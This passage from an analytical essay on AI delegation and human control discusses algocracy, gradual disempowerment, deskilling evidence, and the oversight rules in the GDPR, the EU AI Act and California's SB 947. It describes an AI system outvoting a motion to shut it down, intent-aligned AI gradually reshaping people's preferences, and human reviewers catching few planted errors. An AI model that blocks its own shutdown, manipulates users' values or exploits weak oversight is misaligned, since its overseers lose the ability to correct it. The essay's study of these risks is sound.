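The foundation could lose the power to replace its AI system by applying the accuracy rule too widely. Suppose it uses the same weights for every motion, including one to switch the system off. All five members vote in favour, the system votes against, and the motion fails by 2.20 to 2.03. To prevent this, the foundation could use the weights only for awards and give only the members a vote on the rules. A citizen has a similar safeguard. Her vote alone will almost certainly never decide who governs, but she can join others in voting a government out, and she can protest or go to court before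 the next election.

### Algocracy and freedom from domination

Danaher uses the term pure instrumentalism for the view that only a decision's outcomes matter. On this view, the power to remove a decision-maker is useful only as protection against bad decisions. He contrasts this view with pure proceduralism, which judges a decision only by how people made it. He thinks both have unacceptable implications. Pure instrumentalism would allow an inquiry to mistreat witnesses whenever this made its findings more accurate, while pure proceduralism could justify a disastrous decision if people had discussed it respectfully. He favours a mixed view, so he has to weigh the benefits of algorithms against what people lose by using them.

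*Algocracy* is his term for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can act. It can exist without any machine seizing power. He argues that public authorities may legitimately coerce people only through procedures that people can take part in and understand. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding, so in his view it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

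Danaher modeled this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems those people should rule. Estlund objects that the reasons for their decisions must also be accessible and acceptable to the people they govern. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than experts to meet this condition.

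Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough when a tax authority accuses someone of fraud. Knowing that an algorithm looks for likely tax evaders doesn't help her dispute the particular factors that made it select her. She needs to understand more than the algorithm's purpose, though not every line of its code.

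Danaher also doubts the usual remedies. Ordinary people would need experts to explain the algorithms to them, which could replace algocracy with epistocracy, or rule by experts. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not help either. He cites evidence from teams of people and chess computers, where strong players could hurt their team because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chess teams agree on their goal, though, so they lose less by deferring to the better player than people who disagree about aims would.

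Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions whether opacity by itself makes a decision illegitimate. He argues that secretive government is wrong because it leads to violations of duties and rights, and that algorithms do not seem to be bound by these in the relevant sense. Critics of algocracy therefore need an objection other than opacity. One possible reply is that the authority using an algorithm still has duties to the public, even if the algorithm has none.

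Pettit's work on freedom suggests another reason why losing control may be bad. In his view, a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over her, even if that person treats her well. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit calls the absence of such power *non-domination*. An AI system that chose excellent projects would not meet this standard if its supplier could change it at will and nobody could stop the supplier.

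An instrumentalist can reply that unchecked power is bad only because someone might misuse it, and that this risk should be weighed with the other outcomes. Pettit's defenders would say that depending on another's goodwill is a loss even if no one misuses the power. They also need to identify who dominates, since an AI system may have no will of its own. The supplier or the foundation's director is usually a clearer candidate.

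These arguments are stronger for some institutions than for others. A benefits office can take money from a family, which is the kind of coercion Danaher has in mind. A foundation gives away its own money, and a disappointed applicant may be able to apply elsewhere. The foundation's members can still object to losing control, but they can't simply rely on the argument about legitimate government.

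### AI that does what people want

The arguments so far assume that an AI system either serves people's aims or ignores them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) worry that it may also change those aims. They use "intent-aligned" for systems that try to do what people intend. The easiest way for such a system to satisfy people might be to simplify what they want, and it could do this even if it was truthful and did not seek power.

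They ran simulations to show how this could happen. In the first, a simulated person chose at random among four actions that were equally good on average:

| Reward when the action succeeds | Chance of success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 |

A simple learning system tracked these choices and estimated each action's value from recent results. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it ranked the four actions first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time. The person had no preference, so ranking each action first 25 per cent of the time would have matched her views. The system's biases came from chance variation in the rewards.

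In later simulations, the value of each of four actions to the person drifted at random. Without an AI system, she kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added a system that recommended the action it estimated she valued most and slightly raised that action's value to her. Each increase was only 1/200 as large as the random changes, yet one action eventually displaced the others.

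This happens because random influences partly cancel out, while nudges in one direction add up. Over 10,000 steps, random moves of one unit typically carry a value about 100 units from its starting point. If the system also nudges the value by just 1/200 of a unit at each step, always in the same direction, its nudges add up to 50 units.

The simulations show that a small feedback effect can remove options over time. They do not show that AI systems affect people this way, because Mitelut and colleagues built the effect into the model. They also do not justify the claim that intent-aligned systems will "necessarily" deplete agency, since the simulated person kept more of her options when the researchers limited how far the system could push a value.

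The simulated person also received more total reward with the AI system than without it. Someone who cares only about outcomes could call this a success, whereas Mitelut and colleagues consider such a loss of options catastrophic. But the system had raised the value of what it recommended, so the extra reward is weak evidence that she was better off by her original standards. The same problem would arise for a committee that came to prefer whatever its system selected.

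Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to protect agency as a separate aim, in addition to satisfying people. They define agency as having valuable goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. In their formula, the system adds up the value, *f*, that each goal would have for a person after a possible action, including her ability to achieve it. It multiplies the value of any goal that would become less valuable by a penalty factor, *ζ*.

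Suppose a person has three goals worth 10 each. An action would raise one to 25 but reduce the other two to 4 each. The simple total would rise from 30 to 33, but with *ζ* = 0.5 it would be 25 + 2 + 2 = 29, so the system would count the action as a loss of agency.

However, the penalty has no effect on a goal that falls to zero, because it multiplies zero. If an action raises one goal to 31 and reduces the other two to zero, the total is 31 whatever *ζ* is, and the system would count this as a gain. Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop large gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others. Subtracting a fixed amount for every lost goal would work better.

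A commenter on the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having good options, so an AI system that learned human values would learn to protect agency too. The reply was that values are flexible, and that a system weighing agency against other goals might gradually trade it away. Both points seem right. An AI system could learn that the ecologist values her independence, but this would give her little protection if the system could also persuade her to stop caring about it.

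### Was agency ever in one place?

Some philosophers and sociologists reject the idea that people have independent agency that an AI system takes away. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that people and machines produce agency together. Their main example, a composite based on clinical research, is Noah, a boy whose careful handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic became a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that detects signs of stress and alerts him, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

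Noah relies on a wristband, but it may give him more control over his life by helping him interrupt behaviour that had become automatic. His father worries that he will come to depend on a device that researchers have not fully tested. Noah could gain control and still become dependent, so counting the tasks the wristband has taken over would not show whether he had gained or lost agency.

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) applies a similar view to language models. He draws on research that treats thinking as something people do partly with their bodies, tools and surroundings, and he describes AI as part of an extended human agency. On this view, the ecologist has always thought with the help of notebooks, maps and colleagues' memories, and an AI system adds to them.

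Noller also discusses critics who think this picture is too harmonious. Aagaard points to people who are drawn to their devices against their better judgement. Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which institutions shape people's feelings and habits from outside. Haraldsen adds that companies design many digital tools to serve interests that conflict with the user's. Unlike the maker of a notebook, the supplier of a digital tool can rewrite its contents overnight or profit from what the user writes next.

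Even if agency has always been spread across people and tools, people can have a larger or smaller share of it. Kropp and Renner cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who tied agency to the capability to "make a difference" to events. Noah passes this test if he can decide how to respond when the wristband alerts him. The ecologist fails it if nothing she did would have changed the award, however closely she worked with the software.

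### A perfect delegate and a disconnected control panel

Two imaginary cases help separate people's influence over a decision from their experience of making it. In the first, each member has an AI delegate that always votes as she would have voted after reading the applications and hearing her colleagues. The members stay home and learn the results by email.

In the second case, the committee members meet and turn dials to set how much weight the AI system should give to homes, jobs and wildlife, but the dials aren't connected to anything. The system then produces a ranking that looks reasonable, and it makes better awards than the committee used to.

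| What matters | The perfect delegate | The disconnected panel |
|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes | Nothing is lost, and members save time | Nothing is lost while the awards stay good |
| Participation | Members no longer reason together | Members only appear to take part |
| Freedom from domination | Acceptable if each member can dismiss her delegate | Whoever controls the system has unchecked power |
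| Protecting agency from AI that follows intent | Acceptable if the delegate doesn't change what its member wants | Members have lost control without feeling the loss |
| Agency shared with tools | The delegate may be part of the member's own agency | The dials play no part in the decision |

With the perfect delegates, the awards are the same as before. If the ecologist changed her mind about wetlands, her delegate would vote differently, so she keeps almost all of her practical influence. But she didn't cast the vote, and the award may not feel like hers, which is the phenomenological concern.

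An instrumentalist could count any regret she feels as a bad outcome and still recommend the delegate if she enjoys the free evening. Danaher would probably still be unhappy, because he fears that people with AI assistants will receive good decisions without understanding or shaping them. Mitelut and colleagues would want to know whether the delegate keeps matching her views because it follows them or because it has made her easier to predict.

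Real delegates would make mistakes, which would matter most when the members disagreed. Suppose each delegate votes as its member would have done 90 per cent of the time, and the delegates' mistakes are independent. If all five members would have chosen the same project, the delegates choose it 99.1 per cent of the time. If the members would have split three to two, the delegates choose the minority's project about 22 per cent of the time. A foundation that tested delegates mainly on decisions where members agreed would therefore overestimate how well they represented members who disagreed.

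The disconnected panel is the clearest case of the practical concern. The members feel that the awards are theirs, but nothing they do affects the awards. If that feeling were enough, the foundation could protect human agency by installing more disconnected dials. Few people would accept this, and even an instrumentalist has a reason to object, because members who believe they can correct the system with a dial won't look for another way to stop it when its awards get worse.

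The case may not prove that control matters in itself. Members who discovered the truth would be angry, but perhaps only because the foundation had deceived them. If the foundation had instead removed the dials and announced that the system would make all future awards, an instrumentalist would have no objection as long as the awards stayed good and somebody could still intervene. Pettit would still object if the members had no way to take the decision back.

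## Can many small delegations become irreversible?

A committee that regrets buying an AI filter can at first cancel the contract and go back to reading the applications. But suppose the foundation lets its programme officer go in the second year because she no longer has much to read. By the fifth year, applicants use AI too, and 5,000 applications arrive instead of 200. Reading them all would now take one person about a year (nearly 1,700 hours, up from 67). The foundation could have undone each of these changes at the time, but undoing them all together has become very expensive.

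*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over a whole society as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think the loss could become permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

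Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions' long-standing need for human work, thought and cooperation, which people rarely notice.

Most people have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of the United States' gross domestic product for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Culture has depended on people too, since an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear when their community failed.

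AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. If AI can do the complex work as well, people may have no other work to move to. Companies would then pay less in wages, and states could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and automate much of their police and army. AI systems could also produce and spread ideas among themselves, including ideas that harm people.

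This can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human review of every important decision may be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind one that hands more over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that limit their use of AI in this way to lose out to their rivals.

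The speed of this process depends on how much human review slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the cautious one grows by 3 per cent a year while its rival grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the cautious firm still has 40 per cent of their combined business. If the rival grows by 13 per cent a year, the cautious firm has only about 14 per cent. Some kinds of human control barely reduce performance. In the earlier calculation, the foundation made one or two fewer correct decisions in a thousand when it let a unanimous committee overrule a more accurate AI system. Competition would put little pressure on a foundation to give up a veto like that, but much more on a trading firm to stop waiting for a person to approve every purchase.

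Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as well as protect them, so the state may not shield people from the economy, and voters may not shield them from the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy for one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy goods again, but they then depend for their money on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

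People could stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

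### What has happened and what is a prediction

The argument combines facts about the present with forecasts, and the forecasts carry most of the weight.

| Step | Already observed | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Labour earns about 60% of US GDP, and some states that live on oil money answer less to their citizens | Institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed |
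| AI removes the need | AI does some paid work and advises on some decisions | AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | AI companies have reason to oppose some regulation, and states compete over AI research | Firms and states that keep people in charge fall far behind |
| Losses reinforce one another | Industries have used money to influence laws and culture | Losses caused by AI spread in the same way, faster than people can correct them |
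| The loss becomes permanent | Nothing yet | People can't regain influence even if they try |

The evidence for the first step comes largely from history. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens, and can therefore ignore them. Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so established institutions may survive a windfall that would have kept new ones from forming. But Norway still needs people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, as every country so far has.

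Pensioners are another difficult case for the hypothesis. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies pay close attention to them, apparently because they vote. This suggests that deliberate control can work even when a government doesn't need people's labor. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that a state which needed nobody's work would behave differently. Both replies are plausible, but we have no case to test them against.

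### Why control might not come back

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss. AI systems would be in control by then, so they would have to decide to hand power back. People would have come to depend on AI and might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI would be embedded in so many decision-making structures that removing it would be costly and complex.

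People would need AI systems to hand power back only once the systems had it, in something like the formal end state described earlier, so this need can't explain how people would get there. Long before then, a group might have to ask another person to give power back. If the foundation's director controls the grant system and likes the results, the committee has to persuade the director, whatever the software is like.

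Missing skills and high costs could trap an organisation much earlier, even if the AI system has no goals of its own. They also make each other worse. A foundation without a programme officer has to hire and train one before it can switch the system off, and it has to keep the system running in the meantime. A foundation that cares enough can still pay to reverse the delegation, so in most organisations irreversibility will be a matter of degree.

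People may even lose skills before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to assess grant applications in ten years has little reason to learn how to do it, and an employer has little reason to teach her. If enough people make the same guess, few assessors will be left by then, and foundations will need the AI system even if it is worse than people expected.

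### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others.

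The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the centres introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
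| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop occurred among people who already had the skill. If using AI caused the drop, it did so within a few months.

The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because the researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors were exposed to it. Other things may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 of these examinations after introducing AI, compared with 795 before, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The detection rate *with* AI was also lower than the unaided rate had been beforehand. If the only change had been that doctors relied on AI when they had it, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as good as the old one. A heavier workload, or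 patients with fewer adenomas, could explain part of both drops. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but couldn't adjust for everything. Only 19 doctors took part, so changes in a few of them could noticeably affect the average.

A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have all of them examine patients unaided. To learn about irreversibility, researchers would also need to take the AI away for some months and see whether the doctors regained their skill. The Polish study did not test for recovery, so it provides evidence about how people might lose a skill but little about whether they could regain it.

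Institutions can rebuild some lost skills. The US Navy stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellites had made the skill seem unnecessary. It brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. The Navy could restore the training because the method was in books and some people could still teach it. A programme officer's sense of which applicants will keep their promises is harder to write down, so it may be harder to recover.

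### What experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered the following five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency and autonomy.

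Loss of agency was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, nor among the five that the whole panel most often named as a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks were named most often, by 26.8 per cent. Even so, the experts did not consider loss of agency a minor risk. Their average estimate of the chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030 was between 5 and 10 per cent, assuming governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse. In this scenario, all 24 risks reached at least 5 per cent, and five exceeded 10 per cent.

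This is not a reliable estimate of the probability of gradual disempowerment, partly because five years is a short time for a process that Kulveit and colleagues expect to work through wages, elections and culture. The severity scale also had no column for loss of influence, so experts had to rate it in terms of deaths, financial losses, damaged rights or weakened democracy. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have found the scale's thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. This could have lowered the ranking of loss of agency.

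Other features of the study could have raised the estimates. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, and subject specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with good track records.

The experts' written comments suggest that they were rating different things. One mentioned gradual disempowerment, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if nothing changed and 5 per cent with pragmatic efforts. Another was thinking of people who depend on chatbots for emotional support and might harm themselves. A third expected society to come to rely on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply switch off, and compared releasing them to releasing an invasive species. That expert thought people would neglect the problem over the next five years, when they might have the best chance of preventing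 it.

*Power centralization*, a neighbouring risk on the list, did rank among the five most severe. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if nothing changed. It covers AI concentrating power and resources in particular companies or groups. Many experts may therefore have been more worried about losing influence to other people than to machines, though the result could be much the same for someone without power.

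### Objections and replies

One objection comes from Boudreaux himself, who says that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could make. The daily chatbot users described earlier often felt the same, although few felt more able to influence government or the labour market. Gains like these are compatible with gradual disempowerment, which concerns people's share of influence over society. If everyone can write software, the ability gives no one an advantage over others, and companies with thousands of AI agents may have gained far more. But new abilities can help people organise, check official claims or start a rival to a large company, so personal gains may sometimes add to collective ones.

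Institutions have also reversed automation. In 2020, after the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used a statistical model to set students' grades. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. Companies have changed course too. In 2018, Elon Musk called excessive automation in Tesla's car production a mistake.

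Both cases show that people can undo a large delegation when they dislike the results. But they are only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns AI that does the job *better* than people by the usual measures. Tesla had a commercial reason to bring people back, which a company whose AI was outperforming its staff would lack. The English government could reverse its decision quickly because teachers had already produced their own grades. If schools had stopped asking teachers for grades ten years earlier, ministers would have had no teacher grades to use instead.

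A more fundamental objection is that AI systems that reliably do what people want could help them stay in control. An owner could ask her AI system to warn her when she was losing influence, and then follow its advice. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They suggest developing better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests while keeping pace with competition.

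They doubt that this would be enough, because every system could follow its instructions while society moved away from what people want. Suppose each of a hundred foundations has a perfectly obedient AI system. Each director would prefer a world in which people make the awards, but also wants to attract donors, who give to the foundation with the best results. Every system truthfully advises its director to delegate more. Obedient AI doesn't remove the conflict between what the directors prefer and what attracts donors, although it could help them negotiate an agreement to stop and check that everyone kept to it. The objection therefore answers the claim that people wouldn't notice what was happening. It answers the claim about competition only if people can reach such agreements, including between rival states.

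Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but that people can still intervene.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is hard to test because relative disempowerment could come with fast growth, low crime and better public services. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Ten years of rising wages and satisfied voters would therefore fit the hypothesis about as well as the view that nothing is wrong.

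The hypothesis also lacks a timetable, though Andrew Critch, one of the researchers they cite, has given a personal estimate. He put the chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction at 50 per cent, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. No one could confirm this estimate until it was too late to help.

The individual steps are easier to test than the whole. The most telling evidence would come from countries where AI did most of the paid work and accounted for most of the tax base. If their governments still followed public opinion as closely as before, through several changes of government, then states would evidently not need people's work in order to serve them. Researchers would have to compare these countries with similar ones that had automated less, and check that AI systems had not shaped public opinion.

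Evidence against the claim about competition could come sooner. If firms that kept people in charge of major decisions held their market share for years against similar firms that delegated those decisions to AI, the pressure to delegate would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues expect. If labour's share of income stayed near 60 per cent long after AI had matched people at most mental work, they would also be wrong about how far AI can replace people.

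A single organisation can test whether its own delegations are reversible. The foundation could run one grant round without its AI system every few years, and record the cost and the quality of the awards. If people could still do the work at about the same cost after ten years, the delegation would still be reversible. If each of these rounds cost more than the last and the awards got worse, the foundation would know that it was losing the ability to go back before it had lost it entirely.

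## What rules and designs keep people in control?

Lawmakers can limit what organisations delegate to AI, designers can change how people work with a system, and organisations can set their own rules about who takes part in a decision. These measures all depend on what counts as control when a machine does most of the task. One influential answer comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets.

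### Meaningful human control

By 2015, many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control and also applied them to self-driving cars and automated decisions based on data.

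Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, as well as on its results so far.

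The foundation's filter could fail in the same way. If past winners mostly employed professional grant writers, the filter may have learned to favour polished prose. It would do well on past applications and still reject a good plan from the fishing village. The members could test for this by changing one feature of an application at a time. The score should rise if the project would protect 200 more homes, and stay the same if someone rewrites the text in plainer English.

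Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the filter misjudges short applications but assume the committee checks for this, while the committee members, who know they answer for the awards, assume the filter has no such weakness. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet nobody both understands the problem and feels responsible for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

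Neither condition requires a person to approve each result at the last moment. Members who write and test the criteria in January may meet the conditions better than a chair who signs forty contracts in December. Designers can also give the system an easier task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The foundation could likewise let its filter reject only applicants who fail a written eligibility rule, and leave judgements of merit to people.

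The standard mainly addresses the practical concern. It also touches on the phenomenological one, because a commander who doesn't feel that a weapon's actions are hers may not take responsibility for them. But it doesn't protect any particular person's control. The people whose reasons the system tracks can be designers or lawmakers, so a filter that follows the director's wishes could meet the standard even though the committee has lost its influence. The account is also purely philosophical, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how reliable a system has to be or report any trial of systems built to meet their conditions.

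### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person affected by a decision, such as the applicant in a grant round. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

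The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result, which the word "solely" seems to allow. Its SCHUFA ruling, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), concerned a woman whose loan application was rejected after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't disclose the factors behind it or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

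The CJEU held that the score itself counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score and the lender generally wouldn't have had the information to do so. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so companies whose clients follow a score less often can't be sure whether their scores count as decisions.

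Article 22 protects individuals, so a charity that was refused a grant couldn't use it, but a researcher who was refused a fellowship might. If the foundation's filter rejected her and nobody looked at her application, she would have a fairly simple case. If she reached the final round and the committee nearly always followed the system's ranking, she could argue that the ranking was the decision, even though five people voted. Either way, she would have to show that being refused a fellowship affected her about as seriously as being refused a loan.

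In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court also limited the use of trade secrecy. People are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

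These rights address the practical concern from the applicant's side. She may be able to overturn one decision, but the committee gains no influence over the next one. The wording of these rights may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments are still under negotiation, and another law firm, Freshfields, expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

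Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover much of what an approver needs, but neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

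Nobody knows yet how well these duties work, because lawmakers have postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. A model like the Dutch tax authority's would probably count as high-risk, but a private foundation's grant filter probably wouldn't.

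California's newest law, SB 947, is narrower and covers employers' decisions to discipline or dismiss people. The governor signed it, as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for such decisions, as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

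The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when she is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens her file will see the mistake, but the law seems to allow a reviewer to look only at the timecards, and that reviewer may well confirm it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She is often best placed to spot an error, but she receives this notice only once the employer has told her its decision.

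The law's largest gap may be that it does not define "primarily relies". A California Legislature analysis says an earlier draft required human review whenever employers used an output to assist in such a decision. The signed law gives employers a reason to claim that their software was only one factor among several. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, so they and the courts will probably have to decide what the phrase means.

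### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, which fits the evidence on approvers described earlier. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An authority with an inaccurate or discriminatory algorithm can defend it by saying that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official when the algorithm causes harm. Without the official, the authority might have had to show that the algorithm itself was good enough to use.

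The Dutch benefits scandal shows why this is plausible. The tax authority could have truthfully said that it had people in the loop, even though those people didn't know why the model had flagged a family.

Green wants to replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an authority would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then examine the case and decide whether to approve it.

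One reply is that oversight fails because organisations support it badly. Mitchell and colleagues agree that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, but they think better tools, training and working conditions could help. Trials can test whether these improvements work.

The SCHUFA ruling also shows that courts don't have to accept token human involvement, because the CJEU looked beyond the bank's formal role in making the decision. But courts usually act after the harm has occurred, and only if someone brings a case.

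A third reply is that reviewers not only catch errors but also respond to people who report them. Most experiments on oversight ask people to spot mistakes unprompted. The employee on protected leave can phone a reviewer and point out the mistake, and a reviewer who would have missed it alone may then correct it. Removing human review because reviewers are inattentive would also remove the person she can call.

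None of these replies weakens Green's demand for evidence. An authority could easily meet part of it by publishing what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. If they catch about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the authority shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. Institutional oversight could also become a formality if authorities commission favorable studies and nobody attends the hearings.

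### Designs that make people think first

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen possible remedies, several of which would deliberately slow people down. In *pre-commitment*, a person records her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This mainly addresses the practical concern, by keeping the AI's answer from becoming her starting point. Having a written record of what she thought might also help with the phenomenological concern, but that is a guess.

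*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. Some people made their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, people rated the most helpful designs worst. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the members of a foundation who most need help might improve the least.

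Results were less encouraging in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer. It may therefore have made these experts more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That independence is useful if the AI is often wrong, but it could lower accuracy if the AI is better than they are.

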